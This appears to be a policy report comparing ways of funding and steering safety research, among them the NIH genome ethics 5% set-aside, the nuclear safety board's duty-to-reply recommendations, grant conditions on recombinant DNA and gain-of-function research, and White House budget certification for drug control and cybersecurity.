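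Not everyone believed Watson's motives were so pure. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the project's ethics group, reported that he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had fallen out with the institute by then, so her account should be read with some caution. But two official planning studies had already raised ethical problems, and Boyer and McEwen, two former directors of the grants programme, write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the project had to deal with these to get billions of dollars from Congress. Setting aside a small share of the budget for ethics was a cheap way to do so.

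Watson could make the promise because he ran the office that awarded the grants. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), NIH invited the first applications in March 1989, five months after the press conference, and the share rose from 3% to 5% in 1991. The Energy Department made no such promise until a 1989 hearing, when Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that setting money aside would show "whether you are really taken seriously or not". The department then reserved 3% of its own genome budget.

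In November 1990 the two agencies formed a joint working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine, chaired by the clinical psychologist Nancy Wexler. It helped set the agenda for both grant programmes and ran task forces on privacy and insurance. The group advised on how to spend the share, but the share existed because of Watson and, at the Energy Department, pressure from Gore.

Congress wrote NIH's commitment into law in June 1993. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the director of what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) to make available "not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for the institute for proposals on ethical and legal issues. Watson had already left, so the law made his promise binding on his successors.

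### Half a billion dollars

The institute's ethics programme grew from $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 to $23.5 million in fiscal 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). It had awarded more than $335 million by about fiscal 2014, according to NHGRI's *The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. Adding the annual budgets published since then, with estimates interpolated for the missing years, gives a total of roughly $525 million by the end of fiscal 2023. The programme has funded over 600 projects in 35 years.

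Much of this counts as safety research, including the work on genetic discrimination, loss of privacy and misleading tests, but some of it, such as public education, does not.

The promise lasted partly because it cost geneticists little while total funding was growing. The law then protected it from later directors, and the grants created a field of scholars who had reason to defend it. The Energy Department's share is a rough comparison. Boyer and McEwen write that Congress provided for that share too, but the 1993 floor binds only the NIH institute, and the department ended its programme once the first genome sequence was complete. The department had spent $18.2 million by the end of fiscal 1999, compared with more than $58 million at NIH. The law probably doesn't fully explain why only the NIH programme lasted, since NIH's genome centre became a permanent institute in 1997 while the Energy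 Department's part in human genetics shrank.

### Scholarship or policy?

Critics complained early that the ethics grants produced papers when the country needed rules. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations recommended using part of the grant money for an advisory commission on genetics, because the two programmes were mainly designed to support academic research. Congress did not create the commission, so the working group had to try to both support research and advise on policy.

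That arrangement broke down in 1996. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the working group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews, who by then chaired the group, resigned in February and accused the institute of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing anyone but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the institute and asked why the funding split between sequencing and research on social consequences should be 95 to 5 instead of 50 to 50.

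Collins and his Energy Department counterpart commissioned an outside evaluation. The evaluators reported in December 1996 that the group's mandate was "too broad to be satisfied by any single body". They recommended a smaller committee to oversee the research and a separate advisory committee on genetics policy under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and the working group had stopped functioning by 1997. The health secretary chartered a policy committee on genetic testing in 1998, and its successor lasted until 2011.

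Dolan and colleagues offer two interpretations of this episode. Collins may have used the evaluation to get rid of a group that had begun to act like an independent commission, or he may have moved policy work to people better placed to do it. Either way, the research funding continued because the law required the 5% but not the working group. The groups that replaced it have mostly reviewed the grants and suggested research priorities to the institute's advisory council.

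The programme's defenders answer that its research did reach policy, though slowly. Their clearest example is testing for carriers of cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. In 1991 the programme asked for proposals on such testing, then funded seven studies and brought the researchers together regularly. Their results formed the basis of an NIH conference in 1997, and medical societies used its recommendations to write guidelines for doctors. Defenders also cite the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. The programme's influence on these is harder to judge, because patients' groups and others had campaigned on both issues for years.

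These defenders have a stake in the answer. Besides Boyer and McEwen, they include Dolan and colleagues, who work with a centre that the programme funds. Dolan and colleagues nevertheless concede that policy is better made outside NIH, and argue that requiring research grants to show a direct effect on policy would be a mistake.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a different objection, reported in *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*. He thought the programme studied the social effects of genetics but did too little to steer the research itself, and that it could not be independent while it sat inside the project. The institute's spending gives this some support, since only $0.7 million of the $23.5 million in fiscal 2023, or 3%, went to ethics research embedded in its other projects.

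The ethics programme has still changed the science at least once. In 1995 it emerged that most of the reference genome would come from a single person's DNA. Scholars in the field warned that the donor and the donor's relatives could face discrimination if identified. Genome project staff then worked with researchers on a way to recruit more donors with proper consent. Some geneticists resented the delay, but this was the sort of influence Kitcher wanted.

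### What 5% does and does not protect

A fixed share protects ethics research from competition inside the institute. The director cannot move money from ethics grants to other uses, such as buying sequencing machines, and the grants grow automatically with the institute's budget. But an institute can easily treat the minimum as a target. Between 2018 and 2021 the institute spent 5.1 to 5.4% of its grant budget on the programme each year, almost exactly what the law required.

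A percentage also does not protect against a total that stops growing. The programme's budget rose from about $18 million in fiscal 2014 to $23.5 million in 2023, almost no increase after inflation. The president's budget request for fiscal 2026 posed a larger threat because it proposed merging the institute into another part of NIH, as NHGRI noted. The floor is a share of the money appropriated for the genome institute's own purposes, so after a merger it might have had no separate sum to apply to. Congress refused the administration's plan to cut NIH by roughly 40% and consolidate its institutes, according to *John Edward Fogarty* (2026), so the institute and its ethics money were protected.

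The amount a fixed share provides also depends on which total it applies to. The institute applies the 5% only to its budget for outside researchers. Congress appropriated about $663 million to the institute for fiscal 2023, and 5% of all of it would have been $33 million, nearly $10 million more than the programme received. The institute's reading is defensible, because the purposes listed in the law mostly concern funding and coordinating other people's work, but it reduced the programme's funding by more than a quarter while still complying with the 5% rule.

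The law is also vague about how the money must be spent. It covers "ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project", and the institute decides which proposals fit. In fiscal 2023 the programme's budget also paid for training, a conference and a centre that supports researchers in the field. These are sensible uses, but an institute that wanted to fund less research on awkward questions could use up the 5% this way. An agency under a similar rule for safety research could meet it by relabelling existing work, which was one of the objections to the minimum share proposed for nanotechnology.

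Congress included an exception. If too few ethics proposals pass scientific review, the director may certify this to one committee in each chamber, and the floor does not apply to ethics proposals that year. This avoids funding weak research just to meet the floor, but it also makes the floor depend on scholars knowing that they can apply for money. In May 2026 NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) reported that the institute had lost its communications staff and could not update its website. The programme's advisers felt it was imperative that the institute tell researchers funding was still available. At the same council meeting, the institute proposed renewing its main calls for ethics research with only minor changes.

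### The nuclear safety board

The waiver contains a small duty to explain, since a director who wants to spend less on ethics proposals must give Congress a reason. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no share of anyone's budget and gets most of its influence from such a duty. Congress created it in 1988, after safety problems had closed several of the reactors that made material for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department runs the weapons plants, and the commission that licenses civilian reactors mostly does not regulate them.

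The board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Its technical staff inspect the plants. The board costs about $40 million a year. It can hold hearings and demand documents, but it cannot fine the department, close a plant or move any of the department's money.

When the board decides that a plant needs a change to protect the public, it sends the energy secretary a recommendation and publishes it. The secretary then has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part, and the board can extend the deadline by another 45 days. The department must also publish this answer. If the secretary rejects a recommendation, the board can reaffirm it, and the secretary then has to make a final decision and send Congress the reasons.

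After accepting a recommendation, the secretary must produce a plan within about three months and carry it out within a year, or tell Congress why it will take longer. If the budget makes a recommendation impracticable, the secretary must report this to the president and to congressional committees, including the appropriators. These duties are much stricter than the requirement to answer presidential advisory committees within a year.

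### One recommendation that moved money

In May 1994 the board issued Recommendation 94-1, on radioactive material left over when the United States stopped making new nuclear weapons. Workers had left plutonium in tanks, pipes and unsuitable containers. At Hanford, in Washington State, about 2,100 metric tons of used reactor fuel sat in two ageing pools near the Columbia River, and some of it was corroding. The board wanted the most urgent material in safe storage within two to three years and the rest of the plutonium within about eight.

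The secretary accepted the recommendation that August, and the department sent the board a plan in February 1995. At Hanford, the department built equipment to lift the fuel out of the pools, dry it and seal it in steel containers. It also built a building to store the containers. The last of the fuel left the pools in October 2004. The Hanford project alone cost well over $1 billion.

The department would have had to act eventually even without the board, because it had surveyed its used fuel in 1993 and already knew that the Hanford pools were in poor condition. The board added a public deadline and a plan against which it could measure delays. Even so, the work finished about five years behind the department's first schedule. In January 2000 the board issued another recommendation because so much of the material was still waiting for treatment. The duty to reply had produced a commitment,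 but each year's work still needed an appropriation.

Nearly all of this money went to facilities and cleanup, so it provides little direct evidence about research budgets. But the board's legal remit includes "research needs", and in Recommendation 94-1 the board also asked for research to fill gaps in knowledge about converting the materials into safe forms. The department set up such a programme, led by Los Alamos National Laboratory. The research was easy to justify because the department needed the results to finish work it had already agreed to do.

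### One that stalled

In June 2019 the board sent the department Recommendation 2019-2, about plants at Savannah River in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board warned that a severe accident could expose many workers to dangerous doses, and asked for better safeguards and emergency planning. Energy Secretary Rick Perry rejected the recommendation in September, arguing that work already under way or planned gave adequate protection. The board reaffirmed it in December, and the department stood by its refusal.

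Everyone had followed the law, and the board had no further way to force the issue. The department could continue with the improvements it had chosen, on its own schedule, so it is hard to credit the recommendation with any new spending. The board did get a public record of the disagreement, which Congress could have used to add money or order changes, but few legislators had reason to act on a recommendation about obscure plants in one state.

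### Which device to ask for

Under a duty to reply, the board can usually learn the secretary's position within about three months, but results take much longer if the work is large, as they did at Hanford. A set-aside can move money within a budget cycle when the person who controls the grants wants it. Watson's office was funding ethics projects in fiscal 1990 and had awarded 25 research grants by September 1991.

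The set-aside is also more durable than a duty to reply. It applies every year without anyone having to argue for it again, and it kept paying for ethics research after the working group had gone. A duty to reply depends on a body that keeps making recommendations. The board issued about half of its roughly 60 recommendations in its first five years, and a president can weaken it by leaving seats empty. Its own leaders can also threaten it. In 2017, its chairman privately proposed to OMB that the board be abolished.

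Agencies can evade both a fixed share and a duty to reply. With a fixed share, they can calculate the percentage from a smaller total or define the research broadly, and outsiders may not notice without a list of projects. With a duty to reply, an open refusal is visible, so it is easier to accept a recommendation and then delay the work. An advisory body that wants steady funding for a field of research would do better with a fixed share, if the law defines both the total and the research and someone outside the agency checks the projects. A duty to reply is more useful for a specific gap that an agency would be embarrassed to leave open, such as a missing test that it needs to operate something safely.

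## Attaching safety conditions to research grants: genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens

A fixed share changes how much money a subject receives, but advisers can also change what researchers must do to get the money without changing the amount. NIH has attached safety conditions to its grants since 1976, when it adopted laboratory rules that an advisory committee had drafted. Grant conditions now also govern American research on dangerous pathogens, although the White House has taken over most of the drafting.

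### A pause that scientists asked for

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying a harmful gene might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, acting for the National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the dangers were clearer. They also asked NIH's director to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards, find ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for laboratories.

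The government chartered the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. Scientists had already paused some of the research themselves, without an accident to prompt them. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The advisory committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar closed.

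Many scientists thought the committee's first draft was too lax, and the committee produced a stricter one by December. NIH director Donald Fredrickson held a public hearing on the draft and issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976.

### Why the guidelines bound laboratories

The committee could only recommend guidelines, but Fredrickson could adopt them and make compliance a condition of NIH grants. He needed no new law or extra appropriation, because a funder can set the terms of its own awards. Other federal research agencies adopted the guidelines too.

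The condition applies to the institution as well as the scientist. NIH (2026) still describes the guidelines as a "term and condition of award", and institutions must register a biosafety committee that reviews the work. If a laboratory breaks the rules, NIH can cut off funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA research at the same university. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their staff, because one scientist's violation can lead to colleagues losing their grants. NIH has used its power to withdraw funding against Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval.

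The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Genentech, one of the first firms to use the technique commercially, was founded two months before they were published. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to cover private laboratories, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, required every laboratory in the city to comply, but few other places did the same. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, probably in part because doing so made legislation less likely. Eli Lilly, for example, asked the committee in 1980 for permission to make insulin on a larger scale.

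NIH later extended the condition to privately funded recombinant DNA work at institutions that took its money for such research. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the rules to nearly all laboratory research with biohazards, whoever pays for it, at any institution with any NIH funding. NIH also asked for ideas on encouraging voluntary compliance elsewhere, since it still can't impose the rules on laboratories that don't need its money.

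According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a successor panel took over the committee's work in 2019, and the panel's members later learned by email that NIH was closing it. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* lists the panel among 75 advisory committees that the health department ended in 2025. The guidelines remain in force while NIH considers replacing them, so the grant condition, like the funding share for genetics ethics, has lasted longer than the advisers who shaped it.

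### Advice on two bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises on legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* traces the board to a committee under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which met in 2002 and 2003 to consider how to reduce the threat of bioterrorism without hindering science. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chartered the board in March 2004. Under HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), the board gives advice "as requested", so its influence depends heavily on officials asking the right question in time.

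In 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review two studies of H5N1 bird flu, but only after the papers had been written. Two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December the board recommended that the journals publish the findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had no power over the journals, but they held the papers back while the government considered the matter. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted a year.

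The board reversed itself in March 2012. After reading revised manuscripts, its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than members had feared, and the findings might help health officials watch for worrying changes in wild bird flu. Officials had also found no workable way to share the missing details only with researchers who needed them.

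The dispute showed that publication is a bad stage to control research, because by then the government had already paid for the work and the results existed. As the board met, the government issued a policy that required agencies to search their grants for research of this kind on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. The policy came after the papers and the board's advice, but it moved the decision from the journals to the funders, whose conditions could have some effect.

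### The 2014 funding pause

Laboratory accidents prompted the next step. In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a building on NIH's campus, and the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

The biosecurity board was unable to respond. The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity* reported that month that the board had not met for more than two years and that eleven of its original members had been let go. Officials were choosing new members.

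On October 17 the White House announced that the government would stop new funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Officials also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The reconstituted board met a few days later, after the decision had been made, and the White House asked it for advice on what should replace the pause.

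Published counts of the affected projects range from 18 to 21. NIH exempted about half of them before the pause ended, including work on animal models of MERS needed to test treatments. The pause was therefore small compared with NIH's infectious disease budget, but serious for the laboratories concerned.

The board's work took much longer than the decision to stop. NIH hired a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. NIH's *Notice of Meeting* listed that assessment and the board's preliminary findings on the agenda for January 2016. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research posed risks serious enough to need more oversight, and recommended reviewing that part before funding it.

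### From review to prohibition

The White House adopted the board's main idea in guidance issued in January 2017, and the health department turned it into a framework that December. NIH then lifted the pause. Under the framework, NIH referred proposals likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen to a department panel, which could recommend funding, funding with conditions, or rejection. The evidence that the board influenced policy is stronger here than at any other stage, because the new review closely followed its advice.

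Only three projects reached the panel in about the first five years. Few may have qualified, but the staff who funded the research also decided which projects to refer, and the definition was narrow enough to exclude a good deal of research. A funder that wants the research done has a reason to interpret such a definition narrowly.

The covid pandemic and the argument over whether it began in a laboratory led NIH and the White House to ask the board to review the rules again. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) cover the February 2022 meeting at which it took up the task. In early 2023 it recommended a broader definition and a single system for all the overlapping rules. The White House policy of May 2024 adopted much of this and gave institutions a year to prepare.

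The policy never took full effect. On May 5, 2025, the day before institutions had to comply, President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and calling for a replacement policy within 120 days. This time the White House did not wait for the board. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, called this "very disappointing".

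NIH meanwhile paused 40 projects in 2025, about twice as many as in 2014, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The replacement came on July 20, 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding work that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment and restoring an extinct one. The new ban covers any biological agent, while the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus.

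Proposals that might lead to one of these outcomes go to a single review panel, which is supposed to answer within 90 days. Like the biosecurity board, the panel formally only makes recommendations. But an agency cannot fund such a proposal until the panel has reviewed it, so the panel's advice has far more force than a report that officials may ignore. The policy gives the biosecurity board no role.

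The penalties are also stiffer than those of 1976. A violation can cost an institution its current funding and up to five years of federal life sciences money. Researchers must attest in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and each year the panel may audit up to a quarter of the answers that say it does not. Grant terms will state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, so an institution that certifies falsely could face a fraud claim.

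The conditions still do not fully cover privately funded research. Federally funded institutions must check all their life sciences research against the definitions and report privately funded cases every year. The government only "strongly encouraged" other institutions to do something similar, and it acknowledged that stopping all such work would take new legislation.

In late 2026 most of this still depended on guidance that agencies had until November 17 to issue. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the guidance and the review panel exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still showed the policy as awaiting guidance.

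### Did the money go to safer work?

NIH publishes its spending by disease and research area, including biodefence, but has no category for biosafety research. The usual test for a change in spending therefore has no baseline, so the evidence is indirect. That evidence is better for the 1970s than for later decades.

The 1976 guidelines created demand for safety research by allowing some experiments only in weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Scientists had to develop and test such strains before they could do the work they wanted. NIH also paid for a high-containment study of one of the hazards that had worried Berg's group. The reassuring results, published in 1979, helped the advisory committee justify looser rules. Not much money went into this safety research, but researchers wanted it done because it helped them proceed with their own experiments.

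The 2014 pause produced less, mainly Gryphon's assessment, which cost about $1 million. Gryphon found that data on accidents and human error in biological laboratories were poor, an obvious subject for further research. That December a federal panel on laboratory security recommended a government programme of applied biosafety research. NIH's published categories still don't show how much money followed. Most of the money for the paused experiments probably stayed in the same laboratories, because the pause stopped particular lines of work without cancelling every grant that contained them.

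The 2026 policy seems likely to take money away from risky research without spending it on safety. It requires annual training but provides no money for that training, better facilities, or research on accidents. A proposal under review must include a plan to reduce risk, but the plan is meant to ensure that no prohibited work takes place. Scientists therefore can't win permission for a banned experiment by developing a safer way to do it, as they could under the 1976 guidelines.

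Some of the money may go elsewhere entirely. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reported that NIH's infectious disease institute would review its grants for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and that its acting director had hinted at reallocating the money. Few other American agencies could pay for basic research on these subjects. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of ASM, the microbiologists' society, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should be "investing in facilities and training" instead of risking a ban on useful research. The society's members would receive much of that investment, but this is the only proposal here that would clearly have raised spending on safety.

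### The cost to careful researchers

Grant conditions place the greatest burden on researchers who follow them. A university scientist fills in the forms, waits for the panel and perhaps drops the project, while a private laboratory can do the same experiment without seeking approval. The conditions also hold up useful work. 虎嗅网's article reports that the paused projects included antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

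Vague rules make this worse, because a researcher who risks a five-year ban has good reason to avoid any experiment the rules might cover. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky experiments, is also uneasy, saying in Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible ways of implementing the policy range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

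NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, says in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research* that the great majority of biomedical research is beneficial and that the strictest scrutiny is for work that could create extraordinary biological risks. Supporters of conditions can also argue that some delay for researchers is justified because the people an escaped virus would infect never agreed to the experiment. Conditions on federal grants are still worthwhile even though they don't cover privately funded work, since universities and government laboratories do much of this research and depend on public money.

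This defence works well for a narrow rule like the 2017 framework, which delayed very few projects. It is weaker for a policy that has kept tuberculosis studies on hold for more than a year. NIH has accepted part of the objection in its separate biosafety draft, which would let a single committee member approve some lower-risk experiments that now need the whole committee's approval.

The old guidelines also suggest that a strict condition does less harm if somebody has the job of loosening it. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met several times a year and repeatedly relaxed its rules from 1978 onward as evidence came in, so excessive caution did not last. The White House has to review the 2026 policy only once every four years. An advisory body that proposes a condition on grants would do well to include in the same recommendation a request for money to test whether the condition is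 necessary and a date to reconsider it.

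## Reviewing or certifying other agencies' budgets

A condition on grants takes effect only after an agency has its money. Congress has allowed the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) to act earlier, by certifying or refusing to certify draft budgets while agencies are still deciding what to request. This power over drug control budgets is close to the authority that reviewers of nanotechnology safety research requested but never got. GAO followed one round of its use in detail.

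### How drug budget certification works

Congress created the office in 1988. ONDCP (2021) set out the yearly steps in instructions to agencies:

1. By July 1, the director sends agencies funding guidance. It lists the initiatives they should pay for in the next budget and the four after it.
2. In the summer, each bureau sends its drug budget to the office when it sends the same budget to its own department. The bureau has to explain how the request supports each priority in the guidance.
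3. The director answers in writing. If the request is inadequate, the answer must name the initiatives and sums that would make it adequate.
4. The agency must put those sums into the request it sends to OMB in the autumn, and describe what its other work would lose.
5. The office reviews that request, then certifies or "decertifies" it.

OMB and the president still settle the budget afterwards. The office's main advantage over OSTP is that it sees a bureau's request while the department can still change it.

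The office must also approve the method each agency uses to estimate how much of its spending goes to drug control, and any material change to that method. Agencies need these estimates because many activities serve several purposes. A Coast Guard patrol, for example, can catch smugglers and rescue sailors. The method must rest on data such as workloads. Approved methods make it harder to relabel spending, but totals from different years may still not be comparable, because the office can change what the drug budget covers. In 2011 it added 18 agencies or programmes.

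Reviewing and certifying budgets takes staff. GAO found in 1993 that certifying every programme's budget had proved impractical, partly because ONDCP had too few people. For fiscal 1999, ONDCP sent 14 decision letters, mostly to whole departments, which covered about 93% of the drug budget. ONDCP (2026) requested $21.8 million and 72 full-time staff for fiscal 2027, more than twice as many posts as OSTP has.

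### The Pentagon's $141 million

In September 1997 the Defense Department sent the Office of National Drug Control Policy a preliminary drug budget of $809 million for fiscal 1999, down from the $848 million it received for 1998. The office's director, the retired general Barry McCaffrey, asked for $141 million more. He wanted $75 million to reduce coca growing in the Andes, $30 million for the National Guard, $24 million for work with Mexico and $12 million for the Caribbean. On November 6 he refused to certify the budget and gave his letter of refusal to the Washington Post.

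Defense Secretary William Cohen called the sum excessive. He argued that his department would struggle to spend more than the $12 million it already planned for Mexico, and could not expand its Andean work until Congress authorized it. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight* reported that McCaffrey claimed federal law let him direct the Pentagon's drug spending. His claim was weaker than he implied because the 1988 act, which required departments to adopt the office's sums, had expired five weeks before his refusal, although Congress was still funding the office. President Clinton's spokesman backed neither man, saying that OMB's review would resolve the matter "quietly" and not in the Washington Post, according to Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997).

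The office then appealed to OMB for the full $141 million. In December the Defense Department agreed to spend more, and the president's request was $883 million, $74 million above the preliminary figure. According to ONDCP's *FY 1999 Budget Highlights* (1998), the additions included $60.8 million for the Andes but only $4 million for training Mexican forces, so Cohen's practical objection seems to have influenced the decision. The National Guard got half of what McCaffrey wanted. Congress later raised the total to $937 million, close to his target of $950 million.

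McCaffrey can take credit for only part of this. The Defense Department had said in September that its final budget might contain more drug money. It normally finished that budget in late December, long after the office had to decide. Congress also wanted to spend more on drug control than the administration did. It added $844 million in emergency money across the government in October 1998 and authorized further increases in an act that he opposed as micromanagement.

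GAO's *ONDCP Efforts to Manage the National Drug Control Budget* (1999) followed three other agencies through the same round. The table gives their fiscal 1999 drug budgets in millions of dollars.

| Agency | Autumn request | Office's decision | President's request | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 1,309 | Certified | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs Service | 773 | Certified | 673 | 956 |
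| Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration | 1,438, raised to 1,630 | Certified after the increase | 1,360 | 1,481 |
| Defense Department | 809 | Refused | 883 | 937 |

OMB cut every budget that the office certified and increased the one it refused to certify, so certification evidently did not protect an agency's funding. The office also appealed to OMB for $719 million for its priorities across the government. President Clinton approved an extra $100 million and let the office recommend how to divide it.

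The third row shows the power at its most useful. The health department had left the office's main treatment priority out of its request, so in October the office drafted a letter refusing certification and asking for at least $400 million more for treatment. The office did not send the letter, but the draft led the department, after two meetings, to add about $192 million and resubmit its request to OMB, which agency officials told GAO was unusual. OMB kept the increase for treatment but cut other programmes at the same agency, so the total fell.

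The office had also asked the health department for more research on drug use by young people and on medicines for addiction. The president's request raised drug research by 6.7%, from $679.5 million to $725.1 million. The whole drug budget rose by 6.8%, so research kept about the same share.

### One refusal in more than two decades

In 2011 officials at the drug policy office told GAO that the Defense Department's budget was still the only one the office had ever refused to certify. They had an interest in saying that this power gave them valuable leverage, but the health department's retreat in 1997 supports them. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011) also reports that most of the six agencies questioned thought the process at least somewhat effective. Some complained that the guidance came too late to affect their first drafts, a problem the OSTP memorandum shares.

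The office has stronger powers that it has used even less. It can veto large requests to move drug money after Congress has appropriated it, transfer up to 3% of one agency's drug money to another, and issue notices that direct how an agency spends. By 1999 its officials could not recall vetoing a request, and the office had never made a transfer or issued a notice. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors*, a transfer requires the consent of every agency head affected, so an unwilling agency can block one. The officials also worried that using these powers would damage the relationships they relied on for their other work.

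Certification can lapse without being repealed, because the director has to judge budgets against a published strategy. The office issued no strategy in 2017 or 2018, when it had no Senate-confirmed director, and GAO concluded that it therefore could not certify budgets as the law required. Officials based their guidance on other material, including statements the president had made as a candidate. The director also had less standing by then. McCaffrey was in the Cabinet when he challenged Cohen, but the post lost its Cabinet seat in 2009, according to Sacco and Finklea (2021), in *Office of National Drug Control Policy and Its Role*.

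In 2018, Congress began requiring the office to send Congress its recommended sums with every budget decision, rather than only when it decertified a budget. This may prove more useful than the power to refuse, because appropriators can now compare what an agency requested with what the office thought it needed, without a public quarrel.

### The National Cyber Director

The National Cyber Director, a post the Solarium Commission proposed, has a weaker version of this power. Under the defence act for fiscal 2021, the director reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises agency heads on whether the proposals fit national cyber policy, but cannot formally refuse to certify them.

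The office has worked mainly through OMB. For fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, the two issued joint memoranda on cybersecurity priorities, much like OSTP's memorandum for research. In its *FY26 Cybersecurity Priorities Memo* (2024), the White House asked agencies to meet the priorities "within the FY 2026 Budget guidance levels provided by OMB". An agency that wanted to spend more on security therefore had to spend less on something else. OMB and the director then reviewed the submissions together, looked for gaps and planned to tell agencies whether their requests were adequate. This resembles certification, but agencies had no legal duty to add money where their requests fell short.

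The arrangement also depends heavily on the president. Agencies drafted their fiscal 2026 requests under President Biden's guidance, but President Trump sent Congress the final version, which proposed deep cuts to CISA and cybersecurity research.

GAO's main criticism has been about costs. It recommended that the director identify which initiatives in the national cybersecurity strategy needed a cost estimate, and produce the estimates. According to GAO, the office disagreed and repeated in July 2024 that OMB's rules prevented it from disclosing future budget plans. GAO kept the recommendation open. The drug office, by contrast, must name the sum that would make a request adequate, and Congress can see that figure. Without published costs for the cyber strategy, an outsider cannot tell whether an agency asked for too little or whether the review changed anything.

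Sean Cairncross became the office's Senate-confirmed director in August 2025. A month later, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) listed three cybersecurity recommendations that the office had not yet carried out. Because budget reviews are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether Cairncross supported or opposed the further cut to CISA that the administration proposed for fiscal 2027.

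### Councils in South Korea and Japan

Many other governments have a national council for research and innovation. *National research and innovation councils as an instrument of innovation governance* (Schwaag Serger, Wise and Arnold, 2015) compared 14 such councils in 12 countries. The comparative literature distinguishes councils that only advise, councils that align ministries' plans, and councils in which ministers and experts plan together. These types describe how a council works with ministers, and a council of any type may or may not have a formal role in the budget.

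South Korea gives its council an unusually strong role in reviewing budgets. The science ministry drafts a plan for dividing money among the government's main research programmes, and the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology, which the president chairs, reviews it. The finance ministry must then follow the reviewed plan in the budget unless it has strong reasons not to, but it still sets the overall ceiling, and the National Assembly votes on the money. In 2023 the programmes under review made up about four-fifths of government research spending.

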